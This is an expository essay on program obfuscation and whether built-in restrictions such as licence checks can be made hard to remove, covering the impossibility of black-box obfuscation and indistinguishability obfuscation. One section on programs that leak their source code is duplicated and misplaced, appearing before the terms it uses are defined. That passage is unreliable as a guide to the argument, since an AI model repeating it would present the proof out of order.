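# Program obfuscation and built-in restrictions: what cryptography can and cannot make hard to remove

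## A check inside a program that its user controls

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program so that it behaves exactly as before but is hard to analyse. Developers use it on software they have to give to people they don't fully trust, such as a game with a licence check, a trial version with some features switched off, or a video player with a decryption key inside. Each program comes with a restriction that some customers would like to remove.

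Programmers have scrambled code for decades, by hand and with tools, but the mathematical theory came later. Its central negative result dates from 2001, when *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, proved that no obfuscator can make every program reveal only what running it would reveal. The paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), under which nobody can tell which of two programs of the same size and behaviour was obfuscated. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, by Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), gave the first plausible construction of iO for general programs. How much these results help a developer depends on the restriction.

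### The user as attacker

The attacker here is the program's own user, whereas most computer security assumes honest users and a hostile outsider. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues call this the man-at-the-end scenario in *Software Protection* (2011), by analogy with the man in the middle who taps a connection. Because the user owns the machine, they can read and change any byte of the program, pause it halfway through a run, inspect its memory, set it back to an earlier state, and run it any number of times on any inputs. Debuggers and decompilers automate much of this. Encrypting the program for delivery doesn't help much, because the program has to reach the processor in executable form, and the user owns the processor too (special tamper-resistant hardware changes this somewhat). Falcarin and colleagues expect no program, however well protected, to stay intact for long in these conditions.

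A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the program on a server and answering queries over the network. Whoever runs the server can count queries, ban customers and change the rules later. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommends this for AI systems and calls the control of software on users' own hardware "an uphill struggle". But some software has to run locally. Shevlane's example is the self-driving car, which can't rely on a network connection.

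### The full function, the restricted program and removal

Write F for the full function, meaning what the program could compute if nothing were blocked. The developer releases a restricted program R, which contains F and a check:

R(x) = F(x) if x passes the check, and a refusal otherwise.

Removal means producing from R, by any method, a program that computes F on the blocked inputs. The attacker may delete the check, jump over it, copy the code behind it into a new program, or work out F from R's outputs and write it from scratch.

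In a toy example, the inputs are the numbers 0 to 7, the full function is F(x) = 3x + 1 mod 8 (the remainder after division by 8), and the developer blocks inputs 6 and 7.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(x) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| R(x) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | refusal | refusal |

This program is small enough to understand completely as a circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The input is three bits, a, b and c, worth 4, 2 and 1. The top bit of F(x) is 1 when an odd number of a, b and c are 1; the middle bit is b; the bottom bit is the opposite of c. The blocked inputs, 110 and 111 in binary, are the only two where a and b are both 1, so the check is a single AND gate. When that gate outputs 1, the rest of R raises a refusal flag and blanks the answer. An attacker who finds the gate and replaces its output with a constant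 0 recovers F.

Attackers can defeat real licence checks the same way. Slides from the ISSISP (2017) summer school on software protection show a program that prints "License expired!" and aborts if a condition holds. The attacker replaces the condition with the word "false".

The toy case also has a weakness that no obfuscator can fix. The six permitted answers, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 0, go up in steps of 3 and wrap round at 8, so anyone can guess that the next two are 3 and 6. This attack uses only the answers that R is supposed to give. What any protection can achieve for a real F depends greatly on whether F has such a pattern.

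Garg and colleagues discuss this situation as restricted-use software. Developers can switch features off at the interface with little effort, but an attacker may easily bypass this. They can instead cut the unused functions out of the core of the program, but this takes a lot of time and can introduce bugs, and they often can't tell what may safely stay in. Doing it properly produces the stripped program, E, which gives the same output as R on every input, including refusals, but no longer contains the code for the blocked inputs. In the toy case, E could be a table of the six permitted answers, with a refusal for anything else. An attacker who inspects the whole table will not find F(6) in it.

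### Hiding a check, stopping its removal, detecting its removal

A US National Science Foundation grant summary on Grantome lists three aims of software protection: to keep an attacker from extracting sensitive information, to keep the attacker from changing the software's behaviour and, if that fails, to detect and report the attack. These aims are separate, so a method that achieves one may not help with another.

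A check may be trivial to remove even if how it works is perfectly hidden. The licence condition could be ten thousand lines of excellent cryptography, but it ends in a single yes or no, and the attacker in the slides can overwrite that result without understanding any of the code. In the stripped program E, anyone can read the check ("refuse 6 and 7"), but removing it gains the attacker nothing because the program contains nothing for the check to protect.

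A program can also detect changes to its own code by computing a checksum over it and comparing the result with the expected value. If the two differ, the program can stop working or send a message to the vendor. Falcarin and colleagues call these methods tamper-proofing and reserve the word obfuscation for methods that make code harder to analyse. Vendors often combine the two, using obfuscation to make the checksum code hard to find. But the checksum code is part of the program, so the attacker can edit it too. Learning of a removal afterwards may still be useful to the vendor, but by then F is already available.

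### Why "unintelligible" needs a definition

The idea of scrambling a program for security is as old as public-key cryptography. In a passage that Barak and colleagues quote, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's 1976 paper, which founded that field, proposed a "one-way compiler" that would turn readable code into incomprehensible machine code, partly by adding unneeded variables and statements. Practical obfuscators still work roughly like this. They rename variables, split functions and merge unrelated ones, add branches that never run, and make the order of the steps hard to follow.

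All of this slows an analyst down, but nobody can say by how much, because that depends on the analyst and the tools, and the tools improve. Defeating this year's decompilers is no evidence that a scrambled program will defeat next year's. In the toy case, renaming a, b and c and scattering the gates gives no protection against a short script that forces each gate to 0 in turn and reruns the program on input 6. R has fewer than twenty gates, so the script needs fewer than twenty tries. Ahmadvand, in a dissertation on integrity protection, says that such schemes make programs harder to attack but do not neutralise attacks.

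*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) sets a higher standard. Reverse engineering should be infeasible rather than just cumbersome, as it is infeasible to read a well-encrypted message without the key. Many practical schemes have failed to meet this standard, including the Content Scrambling System on DVDs.

Code can be easy to read and still hide what it will do. Barak gives a short, readable Python program that outputs "Hello world!" only if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. In 2016 nobody could say whether it would ever print anything. Very messy code, on the other hand, may contain a secret key that a simple text search can find, because renaming the variables doesn't change the constants.

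A proof therefore has to start by specifying what the attacker receives, how much computing the attacker can do, and what counts as learning something. The last is difficult to define, and Barak gives two extreme cases. If a program outputs your credit card number on input 0, every working version of it does the same, so no obfuscation can hide the number. If the number is in a comment that doesn't affect the program's behaviour, a good obfuscator should remove it. A definition has to draw a line between these cases. A security proof based on that definition can then cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it shows how to turn any successful attack into a fast way to solve a problem that people have good reason to think is hard.

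### The vocabulary of such definitions

Cryptographers usually take the program to be a circuit, as in the toy case, and measure its size by the number of gates. A circuit has no loops and takes the same time on every input, so an attacker learns nothing from timing it. A compiler can unroll an ordinary program into a circuit if the program's input length and running time are limited, though the circuit may be much larger. Two circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input. R and E are equivalent, but R and F differ on 6 and 7. Eight runs are enough to check equivalence here. With 128-bit inputs it would take 2^128 runs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every pair of circuits.

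An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in the security parameter λ, the number that sets key lengths. It may make random choices. At λ = 128, an attack of λ^3 steps has about two million steps, which a computer can do easily, while trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 tries. The definitions require security only against efficient attackers, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possibility.

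Nor do they promise that an attack never works, since anyone can guess a key and be lucky. They require the chance of success to be negligible: for every polynomial p, it must fall below 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough. So 2^−λ is negligible and 1/λ^10 is not. The reason for this particular threshold is that repeating an attack with a negligible chance of success any polynomial number of times still leaves a negligible chance. For engineers, Boneh, in *The one time pad*, gives fixed figures instead. A probability of 2^−80 counts as negligible, because the event won't happen in the lifetime of a key, and 2^−30 does not, because the event is likely to turn up in a gigabyte of data. (None of this applies to the toy case itself, which anyone can tabulate by hand. It is there for the arithmetic.)

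Computational indistinguishability describes two sources of data that no efficient test can tell apart. Let D be any efficient algorithm that looks at a sample and outputs 0 or 1. The sources X and Y are indistinguishable if, for every such D,

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ μ(λ),

where μ is negligible. The samples may really be quite different. What matters is that nobody can detect the difference in reasonable time.

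Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, introduces the simulator through encryption. A secure cipher should reveal almost nothing beyond what an eavesdropper already knows, such as that the message is in English. The definition therefore compares two worlds. In the real world, an attacker sees the encrypted message. In the ideal world, a second algorithm, the simulator, sees only the message's length and whatever the attacker knew beforehand. The cipher is secure if, for every attacker, some simulator can learn almost as much about the message.

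That algorithm is called the simulator, and we can usually write it down. It picks its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the message, runs the attacker's program on the result, and outputs whatever the program outputs. If the attacker did noticeably better with the real encrypted message, the attacker's program could be used to distinguish encryptions of the message from encryptions of zeros, which no efficient test can do for a good cipher. The encrypted message therefore doesn't noticeably help the attacker.

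The same comparison works for programs. The attacker gets the obfuscated code, and the simulator gets something less. If the simulator can only run the program on inputs of its choice, the definition is black-box obfuscation, the sealed box of the 2001 theorem. Under this definition, guessing the pattern in the toy case doesn't count against the obfuscator, because a simulator that can only run R gets the same six answers and can make the same guess.

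The remaining terms describe functions used to construct secrets. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but, given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find any input with that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random, even though its outputs are statistically very far from random. For example, a generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 can produce at most a fraction 2^−128 of all 256-bit strings.

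A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a function with a secret key that an attacker cannot distinguish from a function whose values were each set by independent coin tosses. This holds even if the attacker can ask for the function's value at any inputs and choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. *Pseudorandom Functions*, by Bogdanov and Rosen, opens with a remark by Alan Turing that illustrates the idea. Turing had put a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

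Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1984 how to build a PRF from any generator that doubles the length of its input. The function first applies the generator to the key. It keeps the left half of the output if the first bit of the input is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then repeats the process on that half with the next bit, so a 128-bit input takes 128 rounds.

Unlike with 3x + 1 mod 8, a PRF's values at permitted inputs cannot by themselves be used to learn anything useful about its values at blocked ones. If an efficient method could predict a blocked value from permitted ones, it could also be used to distinguish the PRF from a truly random function. One would predict the value, ask for the true value, and check whether they match. They would often match for the PRF, but only with probability 2^−128 for a truly random function with 128-bit outputs. Since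 no efficient test can distinguish a PRF from a truly random function, no such prediction method exists.

If one-way functions, pseudorandom generators or PRFs exist, then all three do, because researchers have shown how to build each from either of the others. Nobody has proved that any of them exists. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. Finding a PRF's key from enough of its outputs is such a problem, so an attacker could find the key and there would be no PRFs. Proving that PRFs exist therefore requires proving that P and NP differ, but that is not known to be enough. Whether they differ was still an open question in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, wrote about what would be at risk if an AI solved it.

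### Programs that give away their own source code

So far the attacker learns one bit. Barak and colleagues extend the attack to recover the whole program by adding a third part to J. On input a, this part outputs the description of D and a random secret string, which I call h. An attacker with any circuit for the joined program finds a as before, enters it in the first and third parts, and gets b, D and h, which are enough to write out the original program exactly. With query access alone, no efficient algorithm can even tell h from an unrelated random string.

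## Black-box obfuscation and the proof that it cannot work for every program

Black-box obfuscation formalizes a developer's wish that users be able to run a program and do nothing else with it. Barak and colleagues prove that this is impossible for some programs, but they also describe why there was some reason to hope for it. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide from code alone any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, and programmers often struggle to understand each other's code. Both suggested that running a program might be the only useful thing to do with it.

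### The definition

An obfuscator O takes a program P, here a circuit, and produces a new circuit O(P). It may make random choices. It has to meet three conditions:

1. *Functionality.* O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
2. *Polynomial slowdown.* O(P) is at most polynomially larger than P. (For programs with loops, the condition limits the running time as well.)
3. *Virtual black box.* For every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every P, |Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ μ(|P|), where μ is negligible.

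The notation S^P means that S can run P on inputs of its choice but otherwise knows only P's size, |P|. The size is also the security parameter, so a developer who wants more security can pad the program with gates that do nothing.

The toy program R, with its eight inputs, shows why the second condition is needed. Someone could obfuscate R perfectly by running it on all eight inputs and publishing the table of answers, which contains nothing that a user couldn't get by running R. For a program with 128-bit inputs, the table would need 2^128 rows, which the second condition rules out.

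In the third condition, the attacker outputs only one bit, the answer to some yes-or-no question about the program. Barak and colleagues chose this condition because it looks weak, and proving that an obfuscator can't hide even one bit is a much stronger result. If the attacker could output anything, impossibility would be almost immediate, because the attacker could output O(P) itself, and a simulator that can only query a PRF can't write a program that computes it.

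A guarantee that covers only one-bit outputs would still protect many restrictions. Suppose the full function F is a pseudorandom function and the restricted program R blocks a single input, x*. An attacker who removed the check could compute F(x*) and output its first bit. By the third condition, a simulator that can only run R could output the same bit almost as reliably. But a pseudorandom function's values on other inputs don't help predict F(x*), so the simulator is right only about half the time, and so is the attacker.

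The argument doesn't depend much on F. With a black-box obfuscator, the developer would need to consider only whether anyone could work out the blocked answers from the permitted ones, not what the code might reveal. Barak gives the example of a program that contains the key to all its owner's email but decrypts only messages about one urgent project, so that a colleague can deal with them during the owner's holiday. If black-box obfuscation worked for this program, the colleague could have the code without learning the key.

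### Two programs that no obfuscator can protect together

The impossibility proof starts with a pair of programs. Choose two secret strings, a and b, each of 128 random bits, and define

C(x) = b if x = a, and 128 zeros otherwise;

D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

C is a program with a secret password and a secret reply. D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and checks whether the result is b. (D has to give up after a fixed number of steps, because P might run forever. The slowdown condition ensures that an obfuscated C finishes in time.)

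If we obfuscate both programs with any obfuscator and give the results to an attacker, the attacker can run the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C. Obfuscation preserves behaviour, so the obfuscated C still maps a to b, the obfuscated D still detects this, and the output is always 1. The attacker gets this output without understanding either program or knowing a or b.

Next, replace C with a program Z that outputs zeros on every input. The attacker does the same thing as before and gets 1 only if b is all zeros, which has probability 2^−128. So an attacker who has the code can tell C from Z practically every time.

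A simulator that can only query the programs can't. Suppose it makes 2^40 queries, about 1.1 trillion. Until one of them succeeds, every answer is zero, so the earlier answers are no help in choosing the later queries. A query to C succeeds only if it equals a, which has probability 2^−128. A query to D succeeds only if the submitted program maps a to b, and since b is random this also has probability 2^−128. The chance that any query succeeds is therefore at most

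2^40 × 2^−128 = 2^−88, or about 3 × 10^−27.

If none succeeds, the simulator has received the same answers it would have received with Z in place of C. Its probability of outputting 1 can therefore differ by at most 2^−88 between the two cases, while the attacker's probability drops from 1 with C to 2^−128 with Z. No simulator can match the attacker in both cases, so no obfuscator meets the black-box condition for pairs of programs.

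The argument applies however good the obfuscator is. Code is a short text that determines the function on every input, and its owner can give that text to another program as input. Query access gives only separate answers. This difference disappears if the function can be reconstructed completely from a few answers, so C has to be hard to learn from queries.

### Joining the two programs

The definition concerns one program at a time, so the proof has to get C and D into a single program. Barak and colleagues add a selector bit at the front of the input:

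J(0, x) = C(x) and J(1, x) = D(x).

Querying J is the same as querying C and D separately, so the calculation above still applies to the simulator. An attacker with an obfuscated J makes two copies, fixes the selector at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and runs the second copy with the first as its input. This completes the proof for ordinary programs, which accept inputs of any length.

The proof is harder for circuits because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. Both copies here come from the same circuit, so they are about equally large, and the first is too big to fit into the input of the second. Giving D more input wires doesn't help, because that makes J larger, and the obfuscator may enlarge it further.

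Barak and colleagues redesign D so that the attacker can feed it a circuit one gate at a time. The new D contains a secret encryption key and offers three services:

- It gives out the bits of a in encrypted form.
- It takes two encrypted bits and the description of a gate, decrypts the bits, applies the gate, and returns the result encrypted.
- It takes 128 encrypted bits and, if they decrypt to b, outputs a.

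An attacker with a circuit for C first collects the encrypted bits of a. The attacker then uses the second service to evaluate the circuit gate by gate on those encrypted bits. This produces an encryption of C(a), which equals b. The attacker submits that encryption to the third service and receives a unencrypted. Running C on a then gives b, which distinguishes C from Z except in the very unlikely case that b is all zeros.

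If the circuit has a million gates, this takes 1,000,129 requests: 128 for the bits of a, one for each gate, and one at the end. In a standard scheme, an encrypted bit consists of a random 128-bit string r and the bit itself, masked with one bit that a PRF computes from r, for a total of 129 bits. The longest request, to the third service, contains 128 encrypted bits, so it is 16,512 bits long, plus a few bits to select the service, however large the circuit is.

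Someone who can only query C and D gets stuck. They can obtain encryptions of a, but they have no gates of C to apply to them, and they can't query C at a without knowing a. The second service returns only encrypted bits, and Barak and colleagues prove that access to it doesn't break the encryption. (Fully homomorphic encryption, or FHE, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, would make the second service unnecessary. Nobody had such a scheme in 2001, but D doesn't need one because it contains the key.)

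This version of the proof needs secure encryption, and therefore one-way functions. For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, a short argument removes this assumption. It uses a program that outputs a secret bit on one secret input and 0 on all others. If an efficient black-box obfuscator existed, obfuscating this program would be a one-way function, because inverting that function would reveal the bit. The proof would then apply and show that no such obfuscator can exist.

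### Programs that give away their source code

The attack so far reveals one bit, but Barak and colleagues extend it to recover the whole program. They add to J a third part that, on input a, outputs the description of D together with a random secret string h. An attacker with any circuit for the enlarged program finds a as before, enters it in the first and third parts, and gets b, D and h, which are enough to write out the original program exactly. With query access alone, no efficient algorithm can even tell h from an unrelated random string. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) still cites the result in essentially this form.

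Every equivalent circuit reveals the source, so no obfuscator design can prevent the attack, even if the obfuscator has unlimited running time and its designer knows in advance the attacker and the single bit to hide. The theorem also covers obfuscators whose output is correct on each input only with high probability over the obfuscator's random choices. Barak and colleagues left open the case of an obfuscated program that is correct on most inputs but may always be wrong on a few.

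They also put unobfuscatable programs inside ordinary cryptography. A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign messages so that anyone can check the signature. Any secure scheme can be modified using an unobfuscatable program U with hidden string h, so that the signature on a message m has three parts: the ordinary signature, the value U(m), and the signing key masked with h. Checking the signature uses only the first part. To someone who sees only signatures, h looks random, so the masked key is useless and the scheme is as secure as before. But anyone who has a program, even a scrambled one, that produces these signatures can reconstruct U, compute h and unmask the key.

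Similar constructions give unobfuscatable encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions, and the same paper rules out one definition of software watermarking. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman proposed a "one-way compiler" that would scramble a cipher's encryption program with the secret key inside it. The key's owner could then publish the scrambled program, and anyone could encrypt but only the owner could decrypt. The encryption result shows that no such compiler can turn every secure cipher into a public-key scheme, although public-key encryption can be built by other means.

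Quantum computers don't offer an obvious way around the impossibility result, even though running a program obfuscated as a quantum state may destroy it, so an attacker can't count on running it many times. An earlier proof by Alagic and Fefferman covered only states that the user can reuse. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extended the result to classical circuits obfuscated as quantum states, whether or not the user can reuse them. The proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors, is hard.

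Black-box obfuscation of all circuits is possible in one idealised setting, which Mahmoody, Mohammed and Nematihaji (2015) describe in *On the Impossibility of Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation in Idealized Models*. In this setting, numbers are hidden behind "graded encodings", and everyone, including the attacker, can add, multiply and compare them only through a perfect outside service. As Barak points out, the 2001 attack uses the raw bits of the code, which the idealised attacker never gets, although a real customer does.

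### Attackers who know something else

Under the 2001 definition, the attacker starts with only the obfuscated program. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that this is unrealistic. In their example, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only messages about travel, and a month later gives him a second one for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, and Bob has both when he attacks either one. The same problem arises when a vendor sells two editions of a product with different features blocked.

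They therefore give both the attacker and the simulator extra information, z, called auxiliary input. This input is "dependent" if it may be related to the particular program, as with Bob's two decryption programs. It is "independent" if someone fixes z first and then picks the program at random from a known family, for example by choosing a fresh key.

One of Goldwasser and Kalai's theorems concerns programs much like R, called filter functions. Each is built from a full function F and a type of puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The program takes a puzzle x and a proposed solution w, and outputs F(x) if w solves x and a refusal otherwise. If F is a PRF and the puzzles are NP-complete, meaning that they are as hard as any puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, then no obfuscator can protect the family of such programs in the black-box sense, even against independent auxiliary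 input. The theorem does not rely on any unproven assumption about obfuscators or encryption.

The proof relies on the obfuscated program being short. Suppose it is a million bits long, and consider one output bit of the pseudorandom function F on each of 1,000,128 inputs. There are 2^1,000,128 possible lists of these bits but only 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits, so if the list were random, the chance that some program of that length reproduces it would be at most 2^−128. Someone with query access can look up every bit, but the resulting table is longer than a million bits, and they can't compress it to that length because doing so would distinguish F from a random function. An attacker with the code has a million-bit program that reproduces the whole list.

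The auxiliary input turns this difference into a single bit. It is an obfuscated filter program for a second, unrelated function, and it returns one of that function's values only to someone who supplies a short program matching the list. The attacker submits the obfuscated program for the first function.

Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, extended this to every family of functions whose outputs nobody can compress in this way. These include every PRF family, with no filter needed, and encryption and signature programs that draw their randomness from a PRF. Oddly, this impossibility result assumes that one kind of obfuscation, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), exists.

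For dependent auxiliary input, the proof uses witness encryption, which follows from iO. Witness encryption encrypts a message under a puzzle so that anyone with a solution can read it, and nobody can if no solution exists. Here the message is a random bit, and the puzzle is to find a program, no larger than a set size, that gives specified values on a specified list of inputs. The obfuscated program is a solution, so anyone who has it can read the bit.

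For independent auxiliary input, the proof uses an iO-obfuscated program T as the auxiliary input. T takes any program up to a certain size, runs it on the list of inputs, and applies a second PRF to the list of answers. The attacker runs T on the obfuscated program and gets a value v. A simulator can't compute v from queries. If F's answers on the list of inputs are replaced with random ones, the simulator can't detect the change. But now almost certainly no short program produces that list of answers, so deleting the second PRF's value at that list wouldn't change what T does on any input. By the definition of iO, nobody can detect the deletion. After the deletion, v looks like a random string to the simulator, so the simulator couldn't have been computing it.

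Auxiliary input is a less exotic requirement than it sounds, because Bitansky and colleagues also prove that security with auxiliary input is equivalent to security with a universal simulator, meaning a single simulator that works when given any attacker's code. The 2001 definition is weaker. It allows a different simulator for each attacker and doesn't require any way of finding it, so someone could break an obfuscator in practice without anyone learning how to solve the underlying hard problem. If the universal simulator has to succeed for every program in the family, the equivalence is with dependent auxiliary input. If it has to succeed for a random program, the equivalence is with independent auxiliary input. So, if iO exists, no PRF has a black-box obfuscator with a universal simulator.

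### Are the counterexamples contrived?

In March 2002 a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, quoted by Daw (2002) in *crypto question*, objected that the theorem doesn't necessarily apply to the kinds of programs people want to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues themselves call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It evaluates gates on encrypted bits and prints its own source code when given a secret password, which no commercial video player does.

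The objection is a weak defence of general-purpose obfuscators, though. Anyone who claims that a compiler protects "all normal programs" has to define "normal". Restricting the programs' computing power doesn't work. If factoring is hard, the counterexample fits into constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. In general, it needs about as much computing power as a PRF, so a class too weak to contain it is also too weak for much of cryptography. Restricting what the programs do might work better, and black-box obfuscators do exist for some simple classes, such as password checks.

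The unobfuscatable signature scheme shows that a program can meet the usual security definition and still be contrived. It is weak evidence about ordinary signature schemes, because it was deliberately designed to include a masked copy of the key in every signature.

Goldwasser and Kalai offer a better reply, since people really use the functions they study. But the auxiliary input in their proofs, and in those of Bitansky and colleagues, is artificial. Somebody has to publish a locked secret that anyone holding a short program for F can open. Bob's second decryption program is natural auxiliary input, but it isn't obviously of this kind. The universal-simulator version avoids the artificial input by requiring more than the 2001 definition does. So the later results don't rule out an ordinary PRF meeting the original definition. In 2014, Bitansky and colleagues still described the line between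 programs that can and can't be black-box obfuscated as poorly understood.

### What follows for a built-in restriction

There are restrictions that no compiler can protect. A modified version of the signature scheme above is an example. In this version, R signs only messages that begin with "subject:personal". Given that heading followed by a text m, it outputs an ordinary signature on the whole message, the value U(m), and the masked signing key. A user who can only query R never learns the key and can't sign anything else. But anyone who has the code of R, or of any equivalent program, can reconstruct U, unmask the key and sign whatever they like. Even the stripped program E would reveal the key, because it is equivalent to R.

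That attack works because the developer built the leak into R's permitted answers. The theorem gives no attack on a licence check or a blocked feature without such a leak. It shows that for every obfuscator there is some program it fails to protect, not that every obfuscator fails on a given program. The auxiliary-input theorems do cover whole families of useful programs, but in their proofs the attacker gets a secret that someone had locked into the auxiliary input, not the value of F on a blocked input. A program can therefore fail the black-box definition while its restriction holds.

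A developer can't treat a program's code as a black box just because it has been run through an obfuscator, even a perfect one. The developer needs either a proof that black-box obfuscation works for that particular kind of program or a weaker definition of obfuscation that can be met for all programs.

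## Indistinguishability obfuscation and why it is the best possible

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is the weaker goal in the 2001 paper, and nobody has proved its usual form impossible. Its definition compares obfuscated programs with each other, rather than comparing an obfuscated program with the ability to run it.

### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator O has to preserve a program's behaviour and enlarge it at most polynomially, as before. The virtual black box condition gives way to a new one. For every efficient attacker A there must be a negligible function μ such that, for any two functionally equivalent circuits P and Q of the same size,

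|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(Q)) = 1]| ≤ μ(|P|).

We can picture this as a game in which the attacker writes both P and Q, and so knows every gate of each. Someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two, obfuscates it with O and gives the result to the attacker, who has to say which one it was. O is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time.

Indistinguishability obfuscation gives the right result in both of Barak's credit-card examples. In the first, the card number is spelled out in idle gates, which are a circuit's version of a comment. A program of the same size with a different number in those gates behaves identically, so nobody can tell from the obfuscated program which number the original contained. In the second, the program outputs the number on input 0. A program that outputs a different number isn't equivalent to it, so the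 indistinguishability condition doesn't apply.

In the toy case, 14 gates are enough for R. Nine compute F, and five check the input and blank the answer. Four of the nine work out whether exactly one of the bits a and b is 1. We can replace those four with a single OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of a and b is 1. The outputs differ only when both bits are 1, and in that case the check blanks the answer. So the new program is functionally equivalent to R. But an attacker who disables its check gets 7 and 2 on the blocked inputs, where F gives 3 and 6. The new program is one form of the stripped program E, because it no longer contains the code for the blocked answers.

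E has only 11 gates, so the definition doesn't compare it with R until three idle gates are added. An attacker who receives an obfuscated program then can't tell whether it came from R or from the padded E.

The definition requires the two programs to be of equal size because length is hard to hide. The slowdown condition limits how long the obfuscation of a ten-gate program can be. To make a million-gate program with the same behaviour look the same once obfuscated, the obfuscator would have to shrink it as well as scramble it.

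### Why it looked weak

Suppose P is the only circuit of its size that computes its function, apart from versions with the same gates in another order. The condition then applies only to P and its reordered copies, so an obfuscator can meet it by putting the gates in a standard order and publishing the result. Garg and colleagues point out that an indistinguishability obfuscator doesn't need to hide anything about a circuit that is already in an obvious canonical form, meaning a standard form shared by all equivalent programs.

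Barak and colleagues showed that iO exists if running time doesn't matter. Their obfuscator goes through all circuits of P's size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function, which serves as a canonical form. The output is an ordinary circuit with nothing scrambled in it, but it meets the security condition perfectly. Two equivalent circuits of the same size produce exactly the same output, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell which one went in. The method is far too slow to use, since checking a single candidate with 128-bit inputs could take 2^128 runs.

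In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007), Goldwasser and Rothblum remarked that for some functions such a circuit reveals a great deal, and that the definition of iO offers no intuitive sense in which information stays hidden. Oded Goldreich, one of the people who proposed iO, later admitted in a comment on the paper by Garg and colleagues that he had also been very sceptical about its usefulness. The only earlier application Garg and colleagues could name was destructive, namely removing watermarks from software.

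### Best-possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition with a clearer meaning. It keeps the functionality and slowdown conditions and also requires that for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that, for any two functionally equivalent circuits P and Q of the same size, L(O(P)) and S(Q) are computationally indistinguishable.

The learner is an attacker who may output anything, such as a key, a guess or a rewritten program. The simulator never sees the obfuscated program, but it gets the complete code of Q. Access to that code is the main difference from the black-box definition, where the simulator could only run the program on chosen inputs.

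Q can be any equivalent program of the right size, including one carefully written to reveal as little as possible. The simulator can extract from Q whatever the learner extracts from O(P). So O(P) leaks no more than the least revealing equivalent program of P's size, even if P itself was written carelessly.

The 2001 counterexamples do not rule out best-possible obfuscation. Anyone who holds any circuit for one of those programs can recover the source code from it. A simulator that receives Q can therefore do the same, so a best-possible obfuscator is allowed to leak the source code.

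The learner isn't strictly necessary. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider an "empty" learner, which outputs the obfuscated program it was given. If some simulator M can imitate that learner, then running M and then L simulates any other learner L. The definition therefore only requires one efficient algorithm that takes any Q and produces something indistinguishable from O(P). They kept the learner because it makes the purpose of the definition easier to see.

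### Why the two definitions agree

Every best-possible obfuscator is an indistinguishability obfuscator. The proof uses the empty learner and its simulator S. By the definition, O(P) is indistinguishable from S(Q). The definition also applies when both circuits are Q, so O(Q) is indistinguishable from S(Q) too. O(P) and O(Q) are therefore indistinguishable from each other, with at most twice the error. If no test separates either obfuscation from S(Q) with an advantage above 2^−100, none separates O(P) from O(Q) with an advantage above 2^−99.

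For the converse, let O be an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and L any efficient learner. We need a simulator that takes Q and produces output that no efficient test can tell from L(O(P)). The simulator obfuscates Q and runs L on the result, which gives L(O(Q)). If an efficient test could tell L(O(P)) from L(O(Q)), then running L followed by that test would tell O(P) from O(Q), and iO rules this out. So every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is best-possible.

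The first proof works however long O takes, but the second needs O to be efficient, because the simulator runs O and must itself be efficient. The second proof therefore doesn't cover the alphabetical obfuscator, which satisfies the definition of iO but is too slow for an efficient simulator to run. If P equalled NP, finding the alphabetically first equivalent circuit would be easy, and Goldwasser and Rothblum note that all circuits would then have perfect best-possible obfuscations. Without that assumption, they knew of no best-possible obfuscator for general circuits, even one with unlimited time. They also prove that a version secure against unlimited computing power would have consequences in complexity theory that few researchers expect.

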